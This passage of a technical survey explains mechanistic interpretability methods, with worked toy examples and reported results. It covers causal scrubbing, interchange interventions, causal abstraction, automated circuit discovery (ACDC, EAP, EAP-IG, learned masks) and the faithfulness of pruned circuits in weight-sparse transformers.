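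One hypothesis about the toy network is that $B$ represents only whether $X$ exceeds 2. The treeified network has one copy of the input for $A \to Y$ and another for the path through $B$. In normal use, the two copies are always equal, and their joint entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Under scrubbing, they are $(1, 1)$ a third of the time, and $(3, 3)$, $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ or $(4, 4)$ a sixth of the time each, which raises the joint entropy to 2.25 bits. The extra 0.67 bits are the information about $X$ that the feature "exceeds 2" leaves out. The scrubbed model can therefore use only the correlations that the hypothesis specifies.

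### Drawing unimportant inputs together or separately

When a hypothesis leaves several nodes unexplained, the researcher has to decide whether they share a random input. The result can depend on this choice, as with cutting several edges at once. In the network with $C = A$ and $Y = |A - C|$, a shared draw of 1 or 3 leaves the output at 0, while separate draws make it 2 half the time. The shared draw tests whether the common value of $A$ and $C$ matters. Separate draws test the stronger hypothesis that it also doesn't matter whether the two values match, which is false in this network.

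By default, causal scrubbing uses one randomly drawn input for all the unimportant nodes that feed the same important node, and a separate draw for each important node, so splitting an attention layer into heads doesn't change the test. To change which nodes share a draw, a researcher can add the unimportant nodes to the interpretation graph and give each a feature with the same value on every input. Any input can then still be used for those nodes, but the structure of the graph determines which of them share one.

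Separate draws can raise the score as well as lower it, even though they permit more swaps. Suppose two terms are always both $+1$ or both $-1$, and their sum interferes with the right answer. The mean square of the sum is 4 in normal use but only 2 with separate draws, so the scrubbed model has less interference than the real one and the hypothesis looks better than it is.

### Balanced brackets

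The researchers who developed causal scrubbing tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each, and its normal loss is 0.0003. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. They tested three claims:

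- **Claim 1:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 reports whether the opening brackets ever outnumber the closing ones.
- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 take their information from the position of the first bracket. Head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening brackets there, along a single direction.
- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 reads from each position whether the test has failed at that position.

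| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Claim 1, without the check on the first bracket | 88% |
| Claim 1 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single answer can combine pieces of 51 strings. *Causal scrubbing* concludes that the claims are reasonably but not completely accurate.

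The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent even without the check on the first bracket. It still classifies every string correctly, because any string with equal counts that starts with a closing bracket also fails the test assigned to head 2.1. The score alone didn't show that a feature was missing, but a plot of head 2.0's output suggested it, because the head treated many of these strings as unbalanced even though their counts were equal.

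The 72 per cent figure is also less impressive than it seems. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 4.30 for shuffled outputs. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, equivalent to 87 per cent recovered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds heavily to its loss. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

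In these experiments, drawing inputs separately also raised a score misleadingly. An early version of claim 3 recovered 77 per cent. When the researchers split the input of head 2.1 into several terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose to 84 per cent. They did not accept the increase as evidence for the more detailed hypothesis, because mixing the terms had only obscured signals that the string was unbalanced.

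### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model without MLPs, the same kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied with path patching. The texts end in tokens after which copying an earlier sequence often helps predict the next token. The model's loss on these texts was normally 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when its two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The higher loss counts as 0 per cent recovered here, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for the brackets.

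In the standard account, an induction head forms its query and value from the token embeddings alone, and its key from a previous-token head. The researchers tested the claims about the query, key and value separately and then together, and refined the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
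| Queries and keys also use a window of three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unedited for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of these heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The final hypothesis scores lower than the one before it, but the researchers preferred it because it explains more. Three of the four unedited heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same embedding as the original, so these heads produce almost the same output as if they attended only to the current token. The final hypothesis treats this simplified output as important for the query and resamples the error, which is the difference between the actual and simplified outputs. It also removes the exemption for the previous-token head.

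Nobody has established what score is high enough. In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors admitted that they didn't really know what the percentages meant, and suggested checking whether an explanation helps with a practical task, such as constructing adversarial inputs. According to another comment there, the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later, because its explanations captured so little of the models' behaviour.

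There is better evidence that the method can tell right hypotheses from wrong ones when the answer is known. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested it on artificial graphs. The method identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong the others were, though they also found limitations.

### Interchange interventions

Scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the output to a predicted value. The researcher proposes a high-level causal model and aligns its variables with parts of the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets a variable and its aligned part of the network to the values they take on another input, then checks whether the outputs of the model and the network still agree.

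Researchers who developed the method explain it on the Stanford AI Lab blog with a network that adds three numbers. Their high-level model supposes that the network adds the first two numbers to get $S_1$, stores the third as $w$, and then computes $S_1 + w$. A hidden unit, $L_3$, might hold $S_1$. On input $(1, 3, 5)$, $S_1$ is 4 and the sum is 9, and on $(4, 5, 6)$, $S_1$ is 9 and the sum is 15. Copying $S_1$ from the second run into the first makes the high-level model output $9 + 5 = 14$.

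The experimenter now copies the activation of $L_3$ in the same way. An output of 14 is evidence that $L_3$ holds $S_1$. If $L_3$ held only the first number, the output would be $4 + 3 + 5 = 12$, and if it held the whole sum, the output would be 15.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. It can be low even for a network that makes no mistakes on normal inputs. Suppose the network always adds three random digits from 0 to 9 correctly, but holds the first digit in $L_3$ and the sum of the other two elsewhere. After a swap of $L_3$, its output matches the prediction only when the two inputs have the same second digit, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 10 per cent.

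The researcher still has to find the right alignment, and a large network has too many candidates to test them all. Probes (small models trained to read a feature from activations) can narrow the search, as can estimates of which units affect the output. Another option is to train the network to give the predicted outputs after swaps, which is called interchange intervention training. This produces a network with the desired structure but doesn't explain an existing one.

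### From replacing mechanisms to transforming them

Swapping $L_3$ works if a variable has its own hidden unit, but networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to such cases. To hard and soft interventions, which replace a mechanism outright, they add the "interventional", which takes the old mechanism and turns it into a new one:

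$$F_X \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal{I}_X\langle F_X \rangle.$$

Adding 1 to whatever value $B$ would have had is a simple example, because the edit depends on the mechanism already in place.

In the toy network, let $M = (A, B)$ be one merged node. The output is $Q = A + 2B$, so $Q$ is spread over both coordinates. To set $Q$ to a value $q$ without disturbing the perpendicular direction, one can change the mechanism of $M$ to

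$$M + \frac{q - Q}{5}\,(1, 2).$$

On input 3, $M$ is $(3, 1)$ and $Q$ is 5. Setting $Q$ to 1, its value on input 1, gives $M = (2.2, -0.6)$. The output is then $2.2 - 1.2 = 1$, and the perpendicular quantity $2A - B$ is still 5. A hard intervention on $M$ would have to set both $Q$ and $2A - B$.

Edits to the two perpendicular directions can be made in either order, and a later edit to one direction overrides an earlier edit to the same direction. Ordinary variables behave the same way when an experimenter sets them to constants. Geiger and colleagues call families of edits with this modularity "intervention algebras" and show that they are equivalent to hard interventions on a translated set of variables. An experimenter can translate the activations, swap one of the new variables, and translate back, but the test is much weaker if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

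Geiger and colleagues also break the step from network to high-level model into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. In the toy network, these could mean leaving out $B$, combining $A$ and $B$ into $M$, and treating the inputs 3 and 4 as a single value, "large". They use this vocabulary to describe many other methods as special cases. For example, they describe path patching as a series of interchange interventions in which some swapped values come from runs that themselves contain swaps.

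### What each method accepts and rejects

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* shows that each method accepts some hypotheses the other rejects. The toy network provides an example of each case.

With inputs 1 and 3, suppose a researcher believes that $B$ lowers the output, and proposes

$$Y' = 3A' - 2B' - 2.$$

This formula gives the right outputs, 1 and 5, and causal scrubbing accepts it with a perfect score. During scrubbing, the output node only receives combinations of $A'$ and $B'$ that occur in normal use, so the formula's predictions for other combinations aren't tested. An interchange intervention can test them. According to the formula, copying $B$ from input 3 into a run on input 1 should lower the output to $-1$, but the network's output rises to 3.

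The opposite case uses inputs 1, 3 and 4 and a high-level model that leaves out $B$ and computes the output directly from $A$. Causal abstraction accepts this model because, when an experimenter swaps $A$, the network recomputes $B$ as usual and the output always matches the prediction. Causal scrubbing treats $B$ as unimportant, gives it random values, and recovers only 68 per cent of the loss. To express the same idea in causal scrubbing, the researcher would have to merge $B$ and $Y$ into one node.

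Scrubbing is therefore stricter than causal abstraction about omissions, but less strict about how the named variables combine. Scrubbing also makes all its swaps at once and, like edge cuts, can give different downstream nodes different values for the same node. Interchange interventions normally give the same value to every downstream node that uses a variable.

### Hypotheses that compute the same function

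A common objection to scrubbing is that it can't distinguish hypotheses whose nodes compute the same function in different ways. Suppose a researcher claims that a node holds the sum of three numbers. The interpretation could compute this as $(x_1 + x_2) + x_3$ or $x_1 + (x_2 + x_3)$. The same inputs count as equivalent in both cases, so the test makes the same swaps and gives the same score.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests a reply. A more detailed interpretation graph can give the intermediate steps their own nodes, each of which then needs a matching activation in the model. If $L_3$ holds $x_1 + x_2$, replacing its activation on $(1, 3, 5)$ with its activation on $(2, 2, 7)$ should leave the output unchanged, because $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ for both inputs. If $L_3$ instead holds $x_2 + x_3$, and another unit holds $x_1$, the swap changes the output from 9 to $1 + 9 = 10$.

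This reply works only down to the graph's smallest nodes, which the researcher doesn't divide further, so the objection still applies to them. More detail also can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset. $G$ may be any graph with the same outputs as the model, so a detailed interpretation could match a rewritten graph whose steps the network never carries out. For example, a cross-layer transcoder learned a one-step graph for a two-step Boolean network. Scrubbing tests the interpretation against $G$, so the choice of $G$ needs its own justification.

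### Statistical guarantees for swap tests

Both methods estimate an average from a limited number of swaps, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Certified Interventional Fidelity, developed by Asiaee, adds one. The researcher first has to state the quantity of interest as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, J) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,s(X, J)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions $J$, and $s$ a score between 0 and 1. After $n$ independent tests, the sample average lies within

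$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 tests give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 tests.

This margin holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. People often watch the results come in and stop once the results seem convincing, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee therefore provides confidence sequences, whose margins hold at every stopping point at once. With the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 tests is wider, at about 9.5 points. A second version places imaginary bets against each possible value of $\theta$ and rules out a value once the bets against it have won enough. This version benefits from low variance in the scores, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

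A researcher may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then exaggerate the failures. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by the swap's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the sampling rule actually used. Mixing some draws from $\Pi$ into the sampling keeps any single weight from becoming too large.

The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than the margin. Suppose a high-level model has ten variables and each test swaps each variable with probability $p$. A model that is right on normal inputs automatically passes any test that swaps nothing, which is 35 per cent of tests when $p = 0.1$ but 0.1 per cent when $p = 0.5$. Asiaee found that results for image classifiers and for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small were sensitive to this choice, and that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

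The percentage of loss recovered doesn't fit this framework directly because it has no upper or lower limit. For patching experiments, Asiaee cuts off a similar score at 0 and 1. This makes the guarantee possible, but a swap that overshoots the normal behaviour then counts as full recovery. A narrow margin applies only to the chosen score, inputs and swaps, and a wrong hypothesis can still have a high score with a narrow margin.

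### The assumption that equivalent activations are interchangeable

Scrubbing relies on the assumption that if two activations represent the same value of a feature, one can replace the other without affecting the behaviour. Other differences between the two activations must not matter, either by themselves or in combination with the rest of the network.

This can fail even if a node does represent the feature. Suppose a network stores its answer $s$ together with the length $t$ of the sentence, and removes the length at the end:

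$$P = s + t, \qquad R = t, \qquad Y = P - R.$$

Suppose two sentences both have the answer 2, but one has length 1 and the other has length 4. $P$ is 3 for the short sentence and 6 for the long one. Copying $P$ from the long sentence into the short one changes the output from 2 to $6 - 1 = 5$. The test therefore rejects the claim that $P$ represents the answer, but the output changed because $P$ and $R$ have to match. Copying $P$ and $R$ together makes the output 2 again. Comparing joint and separate swaps helps show whether the hypothesis has the wrong feature or omits a relationship between nodes.

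Requiring the feature's values to match exactly causes problems with continuous quantities. If a node represents a temperature, causal scrubbing won't exchange its activations at 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, although the exchange would probably be harmless. In a small dataset, each temperature may occur only once, so each activation can replace only itself. The same happens with very specific features of text, such as a particular name at three particular positions. The model then runs almost unedited, and the hypothesis gets a high score without having been tested. *Causal scrubbing* mentions a generalised version that allows approximate matches but leaves open how it should work.

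A hypothesis can also score highly because it leaves out a harmful component. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, so a hypothesis that scrubs them may recover an inflated share of the loss. *Causal scrubbing* proposes an adversarial check, in which an opponent can add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. If adding the negative name movers lowers the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

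## Searching for a circuit by deletion

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can test a hypothesis about it. Wang and colleagues traced theirs by hand, which is slow because there are so many connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 run between heads, because each of the 9,504 head-to-head connections is split into separate edges for the receiving head's query, key and value. The rest involve the MLPs, the input or the output. Any subset of these edges could be the circuit, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits.

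*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it, then choose a computation graph, then run patching experiments until they have removed the edges that don't matter. The paper automates the third step, and later methods do it with less computation. Most of these methods cut an edge by replacing its value with one from a paired, corrupted prompt.

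### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries cutting every incoming edge in turn. If $H$ is the current graph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, the cut becomes permanent when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

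The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC replaces a search over all subsets with a single greedy pass. Removed edges stay cut during later tests, so the result can depend on the order in which edges are tested. If two heads form an OR gate, cutting the first does no harm, and the algorithm then keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order changed their results. A pass also needs one run of the model per edge, which for GPT-2 small means up to 32,491 runs for each batch of prompts.

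On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all from a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and these edges covered all five of its component types. Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when the score was the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

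### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids separate tests by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when a node's input changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply this rate by the size of the change that a cut would make. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, the estimated effect of cutting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

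$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP assumes that the network's output changes linearly, which can make its predictions badly wrong even in the toy network, where $B = \max(0, A-2)$ and $Y = A + 2B$. Suppose the clean input is 3 and the corrupted input is 1. Cutting $A \to B$ lowers the value that $B$ receives by 2. At $A = 3$, $Y$ changes by 2 for each unit change in that value, so EAP predicts a change of −4. The real change is −2, because $B$ cannot fall below zero. If the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 3, the gradient is zero and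 EAP predicts no change, although the cut raises $Y$ by 2.

Hanna and colleagues reduce both errors by averaging the gradient over $m$ blends of the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. The new score, EAP-IG, is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which makes the method roughly five times as expensive as EAP.

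| Clean input | Corrupted input | Real change in $Y$ | EAP | EAP-IG with 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | 0 | +1.6 |

Both EAP-IG estimates in the table approach the real change as the number of steps increases. This is not guaranteed in a deeper network, because blending the input changes everything upstream, while cutting an edge changes only that edge.

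Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the loss. In the unedited model, the divergence from the original output is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and EAP scores every edge zero. The gradients at the blended inputs are not zero.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with actual patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. Yet EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then ACDC to prune the rest. This combination beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

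Agreement with hand-found circuits is a weak standard, because people also include useless edges and miss important ones. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and often more so, although both shared many nodes with circuits found by patching. Exact patching scores sometimes gave better circuits than either method.

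### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach trains a mask. Each edge $e$ gets an adjustable number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets the blend $m_e z_u + (1 - m_e) z'_u$. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_e m_e.$$

The second term penalises large circuits, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, subnetwork probing, to work this way on heads and MLPs. Later versions put the masks on edges.

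Training considers all edges together, but it replaces a yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale. In the toy network, with a clean input of 3 and a corrupted input of 1, a mask $m$ on $A \to B$ gives

$$Y = 3 + 2\max(0,\, 2m - 1).$$

Below $m = 0.5$, small changes to the mask don't change the output. Only the penalty has a gradient there, so training shrinks the mask to zero, even though cutting the edge lowers the output from 5 to 3.

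Training masks also takes many forward and backward passes and a lot of memory. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used 32 H100 GPUs to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and acknowledges that EAP is faster on small datasets.

### Why separate scores need not add up

EAP and exact patching score each edge as if all the others were intact, but a circuit test cuts thousands of edges together. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive the error for two edges that enter the same component. Suppose the cuts change the component's input by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. For small changes, the joint effect minus the two separate effects is approximately

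$$\Delta m_1^\top \, Q \, \Delta m_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. It measures how sharply the score curves there.

For example, let the score be $u^2$, where $u$ is the component's input and normally equals 3, and let each cut lower $u$ by 1. Either cut alone lowers the score from 9 to 4, a change of −5, so the two separate changes add up to −10. Making both cuts together lowers the score to 1, a change of −8. The second derivative of $u^2$ is 2, so the formula gives $(-1) \cdot 2 \cdot (-1) = 2$, exactly the difference between −8 and −10.

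EAP can't detect this interaction. It multiplies the changes on both edges by the same gradient, so its estimate for cutting both edges into one component is always the sum of their separate scores. The AND and OR gates from earlier are more extreme cases of interaction. ACDC partly accounts for interactions because it tests each edge with the previous cuts in place.

### How the methods compare

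Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(N) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ the network with every edge cut. They measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and compute two areas. The circuit performance ratio, the area under $f$, favours circuits that perform well and can exceed 1 if they leave out harmful components. The circuit-model distance, the area between $f$ and 1, penalises any departure from the model, so lower is better.

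The last column of the table is for a model with a known circuit. It gives the probability that an edge in that circuit scores higher than an edge outside it, so higher values are better.

| Method | Distance: IOI, GPT-2 small | Distance: IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Distance: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
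| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average, but on Llama-3.1 8B plain EAP matched or beat it on all three sets of multiple-choice questions. Exact patching often did worse than the methods that estimate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this was because exact patching ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because it scores each edge separately. EAP also scores edges separately, so that can't be the whole explanation.

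All the benchmark's tests use paired replacements, which favours search methods that also use them. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that switching the replacement method can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped.

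Some 2026 methods achieve similar results with different techniques. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG in four model families. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search without corrupted prompts by looking for gradient directions that paraphrases of a prompt share. They report results at least as good as those of EAP and its variants on 12 tasks in two small models.

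Other researchers want to avoid starting a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges and reports that the same agent finds faithful circuits for behaviours it never saw in training. Tan and colleagues train a graph neural network on models with known circuits. On 16 unseen cases, the network's median score on the known-circuit measure was 0.946. The median was still 0.926 when the network could not pass information between edges, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges.

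A search can also go wrong when the prompt dataset mixes examples that the model handles through different mechanisms. The search can merge these mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with mixtures of two tasks and recommends grouping examples with similar computation before searching.

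### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A better search helps only if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* using pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same search method. For each pair, they identified the circuit with the lower KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. They then checked whether that circuit also gave the full model's answer (or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer) more often than the other on 100 different prompts.

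On four language-model tasks with resampled replacements, the circuit with the lower KL divergence was the worse one in 13.2 per cent of pairs for learned edge masks, 15.9 per cent for EAP, 20.6 per cent for ACDC and 24.4 per cent for EAP-IG. In these pairs, it was worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because KL divergence compares whole distributions while the second measure uses only the answers. The errors could be much larger with zeros as replacements. Among altered versions of the Greater-Than circuit, the circuit with the lower divergence was worse in 53.4 per cent of pairs, by an average of 25.5 points.

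Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced values, which change the inputs of the remaining components. They selected 100 pairs that the divergence ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, then restored the original values on some of the cut edges. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. The test was lenient because they tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, but for 60 pairs, ten attempts that each restored about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of edges were enough to correct the ranking.

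### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues train networks that are easier to search. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The models learn to predict Python code, and the researchers test them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations.

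To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues learn a mask that either leaves each node fully on or fixes it at its mean activation. This binary choice has no useful gradient, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve when they update the mask. They train the mask to minimize a combination of the circuit's size and its loss on the task. They compute this loss against the correct answer, even when the full model gives a different one.

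At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

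Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found this error in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made the same error. This is better evidence for the circuit than its task loss, because the search did not optimise for the prediction and the test involved no deletion.

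### Drori's replication

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. The main result held up on two of three tasks, one about pronouns and the other a simplified version of IOI, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

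Drori then searched for a circuit that the model had no reason to contain. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model should continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

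The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes still give a search a great deal of freedom. Even with only 1,000 nodes to choose from, there are more than $10^{57}$ sets of 30. However, the nonsense task still depends on whether a name is male or female, which the model does represent, so the search only had to connect this information to the wrong words.

Drori also compared nodes before and after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attends from the last word to the name attended equally to every word after pruning. The circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes responded to little besides names. In an IOI circuit, one node responded to male names in the original model and to female names after pruning. A node in a question-mark circuit detected questions only after pruning.

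These changes can affect how a circuit generalises. One prompt in the simplified IOI task is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned with prompts in which the two names always had opposite genders. On those prompts, matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both give the right pronoun. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule.

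Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random settings and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. Same-gender prompts in the pruning data would have exposed them, but a researcher has to suspect that circuits are following the wrong rule to know to add those prompts.

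### Normalisation and zero ablation

Layer normalisation helps pruned circuits for reasons largely unrelated to the task. Deleting even one component rescales the others' contributions. Pruning deletes most components, so the normalisation before the output amplifies the contributions of those that remain.

Suppose the final stream is $(10, 30)$ and the first coordinate favours the right answer. Dividing by the root mean square, about 22.4, reduces that coordinate to 0.45. If a pruned circuit leaves only $(1, 2)$, the divisor falls to about 1.6 and the coordinate becomes 0.63. The pruned circuit therefore favours the right answer more strongly, even though it supplies a tenth of the original evidence. With the divisor frozen at 22.4, the coordinate would be 0.04.

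When Drori froze the divisors at their values in the original model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Freezing did not reliably make them generalise better. On same-gender IOI prompts, it improved the circuits in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one. The pruning settings may explain part of this difference, because Drori tuned them only once for each model and task.

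Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues use. The tests therefore don't show how often Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults. Drori concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but it would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear.

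Another reply is that a search through enough random structures will always find something that works, and that this doesn't make the circuits in trained networks meaningless. That is true, but it means we can't tell from good performance alone which circuits are meaningful.

### Deleting only part of the complement

A further reply explains that a search over a large graph can exploit deletion by choosing deletions whose side effects cancel in just the way needed for the right answer. It reports similar problems in work on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, and recommends deleting only some of the nodes outside the circuit. These nodes can be chosen at random (stochastic deletion) or by an adversary that looks for the subset whose deletion raises the loss most.

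This would rule out the nonsense circuit. Suppose the kept nodes add 2 to the score for the nonsense answer, while two nodes outside the circuit contribute −4 and +1. The full model scores −1 and gives a different answer. Deleting both outside nodes leaves a score of 2, so the circuit passes the usual test. An adversary can make the circuit fail by deleting neither node, which leaves the full model intact, or by deleting only the +1 node, which lowers the score to −2.

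According to the reply, this method also removes the need to freeze the normalisation. A circuit can't depend on a small residual stream if the adversary can leave most of the other nodes in place.

Adversarial deletion can be too severe, though. If two nodes outside the circuit cancel each other, an adversary who deletes only one makes a good circuit fail. The adversary might also exploit random noise on particular prompts. To limit this, the adversary in the reply must make one choice for a whole batch of prompts.

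### Checking that the circuit was already at work

All these methods select a subgraph because it scores well once most of the network is cut off. To explain the full network with this subgraph, a researcher has to assume that it already produced the behavior in the intact network. Drori's examples violate this assumption, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* warns that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

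One check is to repeat the search on a network that should contain no circuit, as Conmy and colleagues did with networks whose weights they had reset. All their methods found better circuits in the trained networks, but learned masks also made progress on the reset ones, especially with zero ablation. This suggests that masks are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The check is more important when a search has more freedom to adjust many edges together.

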